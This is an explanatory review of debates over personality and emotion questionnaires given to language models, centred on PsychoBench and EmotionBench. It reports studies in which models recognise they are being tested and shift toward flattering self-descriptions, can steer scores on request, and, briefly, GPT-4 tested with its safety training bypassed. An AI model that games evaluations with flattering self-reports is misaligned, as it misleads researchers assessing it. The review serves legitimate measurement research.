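# The validity debate over Jen-tse Huang's personality and emotion tests for language models

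## What PsychoBench and EmotionBench measure, and what is disputed

Psychologists use questionnaires to compare people's personalities and moods, asking them to rate short statements on a numerical scale. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in the same questionnaires because the statements and ratings are text. From 2022 on, several research groups tried this and compared the models' scores with people's. Two of the larger attempts are PsychoBench, a set of thirteen questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotional skill, and EmotionBench, which tests how a model's reported mood changes after it reads about an unpleasant situation. Critics accept the scores but doubt that they measure personality or emotion.

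Jen-tse Huang is the first author of both PsychoBench and EmotionBench, and began them as a doctoral student in computer science at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Huang graduated in 2024 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, working with the computer scientist Mark Dredze. Huang's research there has turned to what models retain between questions. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found, for instance, that a model told to pick a secret number does not settle on one.

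### Scales, keys and validity

Psychologists call such a questionnaire a scale and each statement in it an item. The researcher adds or averages the item ratings into a score, which stands for something that can't be observed directly, such as how anxious a person tends to be. The most widely used model of personality has five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood). The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, measures them with 44 items that respondents rate from 1 to 5.

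An item is forward-keyed if agreement raises the score and reverse-keyed if agreement lowers it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a pair from a neuroticism scale. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the reverse-keyed answer from six, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. A chronic worrier might answer 5 and 1, which gives a neuroticism score of 5. A respondent who answers 4 to everything looks fairly neurotic on the first item alone, but the score on both items is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the midpoint of the scale. The average therefore doesn't show that the respondent agreed with both items, although the raw answers do.

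One response bias is to answer in the same direction whatever the item says. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, is harder to catch because the answers change with the content of the item. Someone who wants to seem calm will disagree with the item about worry and agree with the opposite item, as a calm person would. Contamination is a further concern, much more for language models than for human respondents, because a model's training text may include the items of well-known scales and discussions of how people answer them.

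Reliability is the consistency of a test's results across items, occasions and conditions. A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also assess construct validity, which is whether the scale measures the attribute it is said to measure, and criterion validity, which is whether its scores predict something outside the test, such as behaviour. For example, if people diagnosed with depression tend to score high on a neuroticism scale, that is some evidence that the scale is valid.

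Psychologists establish these properties for a particular population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls on researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems, write the relation between an answer and a trait as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item *i* and $\xi$ is the respondent's true level of the trait. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the item's baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Researchers estimate the baselines and loadings from a sample of people. If another group has different baselines or loadings, the same score no longer corresponds to the same level of the trait. The scale has measurement invariance when, at any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in both groups. Meyer and colleagues single out the item "I like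 to go to parties". It may track extraversion in a student, but a language model cannot go to a party, and what its answer tracks is unknown until someone tests it.

### PsychoBench

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, introduced PsychoBench, and presented it the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, as *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* (2024). Its thirteen scales contain 512 items between them and fall into four groups:

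- personality traits: the BFI, the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire and a 12-item scale for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy;
- interpersonal relationships: scales on sex roles, vocational interests, attachment to partners, and the belief that ethnic culture fixes who a person is;
- motivation: scales on confidence in one's own abilities, optimism and love of money;
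- emotional abilities: two scales of emotional intelligence and one of empathy.

The name of the last group overstates what its emotional intelligence scales measure. Huang and colleagues say that ability tests cover emotional ability and that most such tests have objectively correct answers. But the emotional intelligence scales are self-reports, in which respondents rate their own skill at reading and managing feelings. The team's conclusion that models have "notably higher" emotional intelligence than the average human therefore shows only that models rate themselves higher.

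The team tested five models, all now several generations old: OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They instructed each model to reply only with numbers from the scale's range, explained what each number meant and then listed the items. This made the replies easy to process and helped avoid refusals, since chatbots often decline to discuss their personal opinions and feelings. The team ran every scale ten times on each model, shuffling the items each time, and kept the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, at or near zero.

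To compare a model with people, the team used a t-test, which estimates whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They compared the model's mean over ten runs with a mean that earlier researchers had published for a human sample, and set the significance threshold at 1 per cent. They first compared the spread of the two groups with an F-test to choose which version of the t-test to use.

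The spread in the human sample is the variation among individuals, often hundreds of them, while the spread in the model's results is the variation among ten runs of one program on the same items, with most of the randomness switched off. A significant difference between the model and the human sample therefore shows that this model, prompted in this way, answers differently from the average of that sample. It does not show where the model would stand in a population of comparable models, which is how a psychologist would normally read a personality score.

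Some of the human samples also come from narrow populations. PsychoBench's table of samples describes the BFI group as 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 from three Chinese provinces, Guangdong, Jiangxi and Fujian. Elsewhere, the paper says the answers came from six high schools in China, which is hard to reconcile with that age range. The Dark Triad norms come from psychology undergraduates in the southeastern United States, and the sex-role norms from 151 workers in Montreal. Other samples are broader, such as the one for the self-confidence scale, which has more than 19,000 respondents in 25 countries or regions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "average human" refers to specific populations, not a representative global sample. The accompanying table shows some of GPT-4's scores next to the group used for each comparison.

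| Scale | Range | GPT-4 | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (BFI) | 1–5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1,221 in three Chinese provinces |
| Conscientiousness (BFI) | 1–5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | the same |
| Extraversion (BFI) | 1–5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | the same |
| Machiavellianism | 1–9 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 470 US psychology students |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in one's abilities) | 10–40 | 39.9 | 29.6 | 19,120 in 25 countries or regions |
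| Optimism | 0–24 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 1,288 in the United Kingdom |
| Empathy | 1–7 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 366 in Guangdong and Macao |

Several of these scores are at or near the top of the range. GPT-4 rated itself near the maximum for self-efficacy and empathy, and text-davinci-003 scored the maximum of 24 for optimism in all ten runs. An extremely confident character or a habit of choosing the flattering answer could produce such results, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

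The models also differed from one another. The smaller LLaMA 2 scored 3.8 on agreeableness, close to the Chinese sample, while text-davinci-003 scored 4.9. ChatGPT scored 5.4 on Machiavellianism, well above the American students, while its successor GPT-4 scored 1.1. Huang and colleagues conclude from differences of this size that models "exhibit distinct personality traits". They also tested GPT-4 with its safety training bypassed, and its scores generally moved towards the human averages. This shift counts against treating the ordinary scores as a fixed property of the model, though Huang's team saw the altered version as a way to reach its "intrinsic" nature.

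### EmotionBench

A personality scale measures a respondent once, at rest. EmotionBench is closer to an experiment, because it changes something and looks for an effect. In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) start from appraisal theory, the branch of psychology that studies how everyday situations arouse particular emotions. They limited the test to eight negative emotions (anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment), reasoning that a chatbot's bad moods are the ones likely to make the experience worse for users.

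Huang's team searched the psychology literature, found more than 100 papers, and kept 18 that had concrete situations that reliably produce one of the emotions EmotionBench tests in people. This gave 428 situations, which they sorted into 36 factors, or types of cause. One factor under guilt is broken promises, which includes the situation "You cannot keep your promises to your children." They rewrote the descriptions in the second person and replaced vague wording with specific characters and events, partly with GPT-4's help.

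The test then has three steps:

1. *Measure.* The model fills in a mood scale with no situation in the prompt. The main scale is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which lists ten positive emotion words, such as "excited", and ten negative ones, such as "afraid". The respondent rates each from 1 to 5, so that the positive and the negative score each run from 10 to 50.
2. *Imagine.* The prompt describes one situation and instructs the model to imagine being its protagonist.
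3. *Measure again.* The model fills in the same scale, and the researchers subtract the first score from the second.

The team put people through the same steps, recruiting them on Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and accepting only fluent native English speakers without a current mental illness. It chose up to five situations for each factor and collected at least seven responses to each situation, enough by its calculation to detect a medium-sized effect, for a total of 1,266 responses. The models then received these same situations. So fewer than 180 of the 428 situations have a human baseline.

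Seven models took part, and Huang and colleagues report these averages over all eight emotions:

| | Positive score at the start | Change | Negative score at the start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 47.7 | −21.5 | 25.9 | +11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 48.2 | −24.7 | 33.0 | +3.5 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 41.0 | −7.8 | 22.7 | +7.0 |
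| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 43.0 | −4.1 | 34.2 | +3.3 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |

GPT-4's scores changed far more than people's, but most of the gap on the positive side comes from where it started. With no situation in the prompt, it gave nearly every positive word a 5 and every negative word a 1, a mood that hardly any person would report. After the situations, its positive score averaged 22.2, close to the human average of 22.9. Its negative score rose to 32.2, against 24.0 for people, so a real difference remains there. Huang's team also noted that the intensity of emotions after a situation tends to be similar in models and people, even though the changes are not.

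The starting scores of some smaller models are odd in another way. LLaMA 3.1 began with 48.2 for positive emotion and 33.0 for negative emotion, which in a person would mean being elated and rather distressed at once. People can feel both, but a tendency to choose high numbers would produce the same pattern, and the PANAS has no reverse-keyed items that might separate the two explanations. The team noted that the smallest LLaMA 2 had trouble following the test's instructions.

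In one jealousy situation, the protagonist buys something and learns that an acquaintance paid much less for it. People felt worse, while the models' scores for negative emotions fell. Huang's team took this to mean that models do not envy the good fortune of others.

A model could do well on EmotionBench by responding gloomily to every story. To check for this, the team rewrote one situation per factor to have a positive or neutral outcome (in one, the parent now keeps every promise) and tested GPT-3.5 on the new versions. Its positive score was 14.3 points higher than with the unpleasant versions, and its negative score was 10.4 points lower. This rules out indiscriminate gloom, at least for this model. A simpler explanation is still possible, which is that the model matches emotion words to kinds of story, as competent readers can do without feeling anything.

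The PANAS makes such recognition easy because it names the emotions. Huang's team therefore added eight scales, one per emotion, that ask about the emotion indirectly. The one for anger includes the item "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person." When GPT-3.5 answered these scales after reading the same situations, only its depression score changed significantly, from 0.2 to 6.6. The team concluded that the model cannot connect a situation with other situations that arouse the same emotion. That conclusion may be too harsh, or at least premature, because the human participants answered only the PANAS, so no one knows how much their scores on the indirect scales would have changed. Several of these scales also ask about lasting tendencies, and an annoying conversation with classmates might not change how a person answers a question about the urge to hit people.

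### Three views of the scores

Huang argues that scales written for people can usefully describe a language model. In the slides for their conference talk, Huang and colleagues describe a future in which AI and humans live and work in one society, and call evaluating human-like abilities the key first step towards it. On this view, a psychological portrait can help developers find biases and tailor assistants to their users, and can help social scientists judge whether models could stand in for people in surveys. The team has also examined whether the scales suit models. An earlier study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 the BFI in some 2,500 variations of the prompt, and both benchmarks check scores against behaviour, one by assigning roles to a model and the other by counting its refusals. In defence of the emotion scales,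 Huang's team also cites *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Serapio-García and colleagues set out a procedure for testing construct validity. They gave models two personality tests under 1,250 combinations of invented biographies and instructions, and checked whether scores for the same trait agreed across tests and scores for different traits stayed distinct. The team's wording on whether models feel anything has changed. The EmotionBench preprint's subtitle included the phrase "How LLMs Feel", whereas the title of the NeurIPS version, *Apathetic or Empathetic?* (2024), refers to "Emotional Alignments with Humans", which requires only that a model's answers resemble people's, although the abstract still mentions the models' feelings.

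Since the benchmarks first appeared, other researchers have argued that questionnaires might work on models in principle but that the scores so far are unvalidated or distorted. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) questioned self-assessment tests because a reliable answer should not depend on the order of the options, and called for better tools. A review a year later, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024), found no consensus on the results even for a single model, and judged that the validity of human psychometrics for models "has not yet been verified". Meyer and colleagues go further, attributing most of the apparent differences between the 56 models they tested on personality and risk preference to response bias. They propose psychometric remedies, either balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items or using a statistical model that separates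 the trait from the bias. They allow that instruments made for people may still prove invalid for models, and they warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Their data do not include emotion scales, so they are not evidence against EmotionBench.

The most radical critics hold that human personality and emotion are the wrong constructs for a model, so a better-balanced scale would not help. Sühr and colleagues compare giving models human personality tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the device displays a number. They call it an "ontological error" to read human traits into such scores, and cite the PsychoBench paper as an example. They object that psychologists calibrated the scales for a population that does not include models. More fundamentally, they argue that the Big Five summarise regularities in the behaviour of beings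 with bodies and social lives, and that models' behaviour may vary along other dimensions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) likewise holds that human inventories fail to capture traits specific to language models. Neither argument proves that a model has no personality, and Sühr and colleagues say nobody can prove this. Researchers can, however, test for measurement invariance. In their earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr and colleagues found that models' answers do not vary together in the patterns that people's answers form. Huang and colleagues rely on a different standard, whether the scores correspond to what a model does. A scale might meet that standard and fail the test of invariance, in which case it would predict something about the model without measuring personality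 in the human sense.

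## Whether the answers stay the same when the prompt changes

A model's score can't predict what it will do unless the model gives much the same answers each time. Small changes to a questionnaire, such as reversing the order of the options on a personality test, hardly change people's scores. In 2023 several groups of researchers reported that language models are far more sensitive to such changes. Huang's team disagreed, at least about the more capable models.

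### The early tests

In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Xiaoyang Song and colleagues gave five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, about 1,000 Big Five items with the answer options in both orders. Reversing the options cut OPT-13B's neuroticism score from 3.55 to 2.38. GPT-NeoX-20B picked "very accurate" for 99 per cent of the items, whatever they described. All five were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it's doubtful that their choices were answers to the questions at all.

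Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested 17 models on 693 questions from 39 questionnaires. Simple changes to the prompt made the models markedly worse at answering, and most models did not reliably reverse their answers when the researchers negated the questions.

The result most directly relevant to Huang's work comes from *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, by Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023). They compared three prompts that other groups had already used for personality tests. One labels the options with letters, one numbers them, and the third, from Huang's team, asks for a score from 1 to 5. With 300 items, ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 on the first prompt, 3.32 on the second and 2.57 on the third. Gupta and colleagues also reversed the options. Across the two experiments,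 they found significant differences in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, and in 19 to 26 of 30 for three sizes of LLaMA 2.

The third prompt, unusually, defined 1 as agreement and 5 as disagreement, which may explain part of this. When Gupta's team swapped the two ends, ChatGPT's openness went from 2.57 to 3.60 and its neuroticism from 2.52 to 3.55. On all five traits the two scores add up to roughly 6, as they would if ChatGPT gave the same digits whichever end meant "agree". They would also add up to 6 if ChatGPT applied both scales correctly and the researchers forgot to convert the answers after the swap. In either case, the difference would come from a misapplied scale or a scoring error rather than a change of personality.

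Other researchers varied the date or the language of the test. Bodroza, Dinic and Bojic (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, tested seven models at two different times and found limited stability. Scimex's press release on the work, *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, lists Llama 3 and GPT-4o as the more consistent models and GPT-4 and Gemini as the more variable ones. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, gave GPT-3 a ten-item test and obtained usable answers in nine languages. GPT-3's agreeableness averaged 6.1 out of 7 in English and 3.2 in Spanish. The gap is very large, but the test has only two items per trait, so a single odd answer can change a score considerably.

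### Huang's 2,500 settings

Huang's team first posted its own study in May 2023, some months before PsychoBench, as *ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ*. ENFJ and ISTJ are personality types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Gupta's third prompt comes from this version. A later version was titled *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) then published the study at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, as *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*.

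Most earlier studies changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Huang's team varied five and tested every combination, for a total of 2,500 settings (5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2).

| What changed | Versions | Largest difference for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5, taken from earlier studies | 0.14 |
| Wording of the items | 5, the original and four paraphrases | 0.29 |
| Language | 10 | 0.14 |
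| Labels of the options | 5 (Arabic numerals, and Roman numerals and letters in both cases) | 0.14 |
| Order of the options | 2 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the largest gap on any of the five traits between the average score under one version and the average under all the others.

In each setting, GPT-3.5 answered the 44 items of the BFI once, at temperature zero. Huang's team shuffled the items and sent between 17 and 27 of them at a time. The five trait scores from each setting form one point in a five-dimensional space. An algorithm that looks for points far from any dense cluster flagged 61 of the 2,500 points, or 2.4 per cent, as outliers. Nearly all of them came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that labelled the answer options with Arabic numerals and listed them from agreement down to disagreement. The team suspects that the model understands those languages less well. The prompt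 that may have confused ChatGPT in Gupta's experiment used the same numerals and order.

With 27 versions and five traits, there were 135 comparisons, and Huang and colleagues count seven with a difference above 0.15. Five come from the wording of the items. The other two are one result counted twice, because comparing ascending with descending order is the same as comparing descending with ascending.

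Across all settings, the standard deviations of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on the trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. The appendix gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5, from 0.38 to 0.44. In a side experiment with 100 of the settings, the team compared the original order of the items with shuffled orders and found no significant difference.

To test stability over time, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the BFI every two weeks from mid-September 2023, while OpenAI kept updating the model. Each trait's average varied by at most 0.28 between its highest and lowest sessions. They concluded that the model has satisfactory internal consistency and test-retest reliability on the BFI, but acknowledged that this does not establish validity.

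### What the statistics can bear

The small size of the differences is the best evidence for Huang's case. The significance tests are weaker evidence because the team treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. In the retest, it compared the highest and lowest sessions with the overall average and concluded that the means were equal wherever the difference was not significant. It should have used an equivalence test, in which the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter and then checks whether the data rule it out. One of the ten retest comparisons, for agreeableness, was significant. The team also writes that most versions in the main experiment do not differ significantly from the rest, but roughly two-thirds of the p-values in the appendix are below 0.05. With hundreds of results on each side, even trivial gaps reach significance. These p-values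 therefore do not seriously undermine the study, but they mean its argument has to rest on the size of the gaps.

Most of the gaps are small, except those from rewording the items. One set of paraphrases gave extraversion scores 0.26 above the rest, and another gave scores 0.29 below. The two sets were about 0.44 points apart, more than the 0.3 between GPT-4 and the Chinese sample on the same trait in PsychoBench. A researcher who chose a different paraphrase could have reported the opposite result.

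The comparison with the spread among people is harder to defend, because random answers would also produce a narrower spread than people's. Huang's team takes the comparison as evidence that GPT-3.5 doesn't answer at random. But if a respondent picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, scores averaged over eight to ten items would have a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.5, well below the human figure. GPT-3.5's average scores do rule out chance, since random answers would centre on 3 and it scored 4.3 on openness and 2.4 on neuroticism. A habit of choosing the same kind of answer could also keep scores steady, so a narrow spread alone is poor evidence of a trait.

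There is a more basic problem with the human benchmark. Psychologists usually define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between respondents:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between respondents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one respondent's scores across occasions or versions of the test. With a standard deviation of 0.7 between people and 0.3 within the model, the formula gives 0.84, which is respectable. But PsychoBench also compares models with one another. The respondents are then models, which differ much less than people do.

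The appendix to the reliability study has the figures for a rough calculation, because Huang's team ran the same 2,500 settings on three more models:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.31 (0.44) | 4.15 (0.39) | 3.89 (0.43) | 4.13 (0.38) | 2.35 (0.42) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.77 (0.87) | 4.50 (0.80) | 3.58 (0.82) | 4.30 (0.81) | 1.48 (0.72) |
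| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.15 (0.53) | 4.08 (0.48) | 3.55 (0.52) | 4.22 (0.46) | 2.36 (0.52) |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 3.94 (0.75) | 4.19 (0.67) | 3.15 (0.78) | 4.07 (0.65) | 2.13 (0.73) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across settings. With these numbers, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.3 for neuroticism, between 0.1 and 0.2 for openness and extraversion, and less than 0.1 for the other two traits. Four models are far too few for a firm estimate, but *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, similarly found that differences between models account for only 3 per cent of the variance in Big Five scores.

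Using one fixed prompt for every model, as PsychoBench does, doesn't solve the problem of prompt sensitivity if prompts affect models differently, and Gupta's data suggest they do. ChatGPT scored higher on openness than the largest LLaMA 2 (4.48 to 4.29) when the lettered options were in their original order, but lower (4.03 to 4.40) when they were reversed.

The table also fits poorly with the study's own conclusions. GPT-4-Turbo varied across prompts about as much as people differ from one another, and more than LLaMA 3.1 on every trait except neuroticism. Huang's team nevertheless called GPT-4-Turbo satisfactorily consistent and LLaMA 3.1 less so, judging by how the points cluster in a plot. Outliers may have inflated GPT-4-Turbo's figures, but they make up 5.6 per cent of its results and 4.4 per cent of LLaMA 3.1's. The paper's conclusion omits LLaMA 3.1 from its list of stable models,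 whereas the abstract of the published version lists it as consistent.

The claim of internal consistency has the least support. Internal consistency means that respondents who agree with one item for a trait tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the items and instructions rule it out. They measured whether trait averages stay stable when the prompt changes, which is a different but also useful property.

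Alpha is difficult to calculate for a model because it requires a population of respondents. Serapio-García's team created one by giving a single model many personas. Gupta and colleagues reject this method, comparing it to asking one person to play many characters and then declaring the test reliable.

### Huang's replies, and what newer models show

Huang and colleagues answer their critics in the reliability study. They object that Song's and Shu's results came from models that were smaller and less versatile than GPT-3.5. This objection is partly fair, particularly for Song's base models.

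Huang's team's reply to Gupta's team is less convincing. It attributes the disagreement to method, saying that Gupta's team chose the most likely of 5 or 10 responses while Huang's team used the average. In fact, Gupta's team set the temperature almost to zero, took one answer per item and averaged the 60 answers for each trait. Gupta's team mentions 5 or 10 responses only as what a researcher would need at a higher temperature. Other differences between the studies could matter more. Gupta's team used a different questionnaire and put one item in each prompt, while Huang's team put about 20 in each.

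Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about size in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. They gave the models the BFI and a Dark Triad scale, putting the items in 250 different orders and writing 100 paraphrases of each. Larger models gave steadier answers, as Huang's team would expect. But even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on individual items when only the order changed. Part of the improvement may also come from larger models giving more extreme scores, since a score at the top of the scale has little room to vary.

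Tosato and colleagues call this instability substantial. That may be true for a single answer, but the instability is less of a concern for a trait score, which averages several answers. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. If ten such items vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The errors cancel much less if a new order pushes several answers in the same direction. Tosato's figures are for items and Huang's are for traits, so the figures contradict each other less than the papers' conclusions do.

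Some of Tosato's other findings are harder to square with the idea that better models will fix the problem:

- Paraphrasing made the answers of models with more than 50 billion parameters significantly more variable than reordering alone, although there were only four such models.
- Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation, in a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers think that a model constructs a different justification each time and follows it to a different answer.
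- Rewriting the items to suit a chatbot ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not make the answers more stable.

Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation helped the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. A similar effect might have made GPT-3.5's answers more consistent in Huang's study, where each prompt contained many items.

Studies that find stable personalities tend to vary the prompt less. *PTCBENCH* (2026) ran each system five times under neutral conditions, found very little variation and called the result a stable baseline. Repeating a test under the same conditions does not show whether new wording would change the scores. When *PTCBENCH* added a location or a life event to the prompt, the scores changed, most of all in AutoGen, a framework in which several AI agents work together.

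Huang's team asked GPT-3.5 to write a short emotional story before it took the Big Five Inventory. Its neuroticism score averaged 2.45 after an anxious story and 2.00 after a calm one, a gap of about twice the standard deviation within either condition. The team nonetheless concluded that the mood of the conversation does not alter the model's traits. In a person, the gap might reflect a passing mood, but the score still changed, and users' conversations with chatbots are rarely neutral.

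Steady answers can also hide changes that observers notice. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers assigned personas to models and followed them through long conversations. Between the sixth and the eighteenth turn, the models' ratings of themselves barely changed, but observers' ratings of the most pronounced personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

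### Memorised tests

A model's answers could also be consistent because the test items were in its training data. To guard against this, Huang's team had GPT-4 paraphrase the items and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. If a model gives similar answers to wordings it has never seen, it is probably not repeating memorized ones.

Psychologists validated the original sentences, and Huang and colleagues concede that rewording or translating a scale could damage its reliability and validity. If the scores then change, the model may no longer be recalling a memorised answer, or the new wording may measure something slightly different. Either could explain GPT-3.5's results. The first wording in the team's table, presumably the original, gave agreeableness scores 0.17 higher than the paraphrases and neuroticism scores 0.15 lower. The two causes are even harder to separate for EmotionBench's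 mood words, because a paraphrase of "afraid" is another emotion.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested what 21 models had learned about four questionnaires, including the BFI. In one test, they gave each model only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, asked for the item's text, and scored how close the reply was in meaning to the real item. The average score was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 they got by comparing each item with a short definition of its trait. So most models could roughly match the questionnaire's subject but couldn't recite its items. The strongest models did better. GPT-5 scored 0.56, and when the researchers hid an item's key word, it supplied the right one 79 per cent of the time.

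The models knew much more about how the tests work. They matched items to traits almost perfectly, averaging 0.94 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.2 on the BFI. Han's team counts this as contamination, but it need not be, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "is talkative" belongs to it. The researchers also asked models to choose answers that would produce a particular score. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, while random answers missed it by 1.7.

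Most of the 21 models had weak recall, which makes it less likely that GPT-3.5's answers in Huang's study came from memory word for word, although GPT-3.5 was not among them. But paraphrasing does not stop a model from recognising what an item measures and which answer looks good, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that information. Han and colleagues showed that models can steer their scores when told to. They did not test whether models do so unprompted, or whether familiarity with a questionnaire changes their ordinary scores. Comparing an established scale with a newly written one would come closer to an answer, but researchers would first have to validate the new scale.

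## Whether the scores reflect traits or answering habits

Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content, can produce scores as stable as a trait would. Reverse-keyed items help distinguish the two, because a yes-sayer agrees with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

### Agreeing with opposites

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues gave Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. They reversed the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on the forward-keyed ones. The result, which they call "agree bias", should be near zero for someone who responds to the content of the items, and it is 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. People averaged close to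 zero. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5, a level that fewer than 1 in 200 people reach. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people but still within the normal range.

Huang's team replied in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* that the items are not strict negations of one another, which weakens the measure. The items are indeed only loosely opposed. A person can enjoy parties and still be quiet with strangers, so agreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction. But the million people answered the same statements, and their average was near zero. The reply works only if models read the items differently from people, which would itself be a reason not to compare the models' scores with human scores. Strict negations also have a drawback, since models often mishandle the word "not".

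Sühr and colleagues also looked for the five traits in the models' answers. When people take the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, the items fall into five groups. Items within each group vary together, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. The team had each model fill in the BFI-2 as 100 personas, short self-descriptions containing statements such as "I love to hike." No model reproduced the five groups under any prompt. Cronbach's alpha still ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, against 0.87 for people, so a researcher who calculated only alpha would have concluded that the test worked.

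The five-trait model does not fit people perfectly either. They scored 0.71 on an index where 0.95 counts as acceptable, while GPT-4 scored between 0.53 and 0.58. The personas may partly explain GPT-4's poor fit, because a fondness for hiking gives a model little basis for answering an item about anxiety. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the BFI when 11 models answered as personas, which matches the figures for people. Yes-saying alone could not produce such alphas on a scale with reverse-keyed items. So models can answer by content when given a persona, but PsychoBench mostly compares models without one.

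### Flattering answers

Besides yes-saying, a habit of giving flattering answers can distort a score. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many items a model saw at once by splitting a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 answered single items fairly close to the midpoint, but with 20 items in the prompt, its scores on all five traits moved in the flattering direction.

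| GPT-4's score (1–5) | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change is 0.82 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Salecha and colleagues think models infer from the items that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality test from five items more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five items at once.

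The team also reverse-keyed the whole questionnaire. GPT-4's scores still moved in the flattering direction with larger batches, though by about half as much as before. If larger batches had only made the model agree more, its scores would have moved in the unflattering direction. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which suggests that the model was not just repeating memorised answers.

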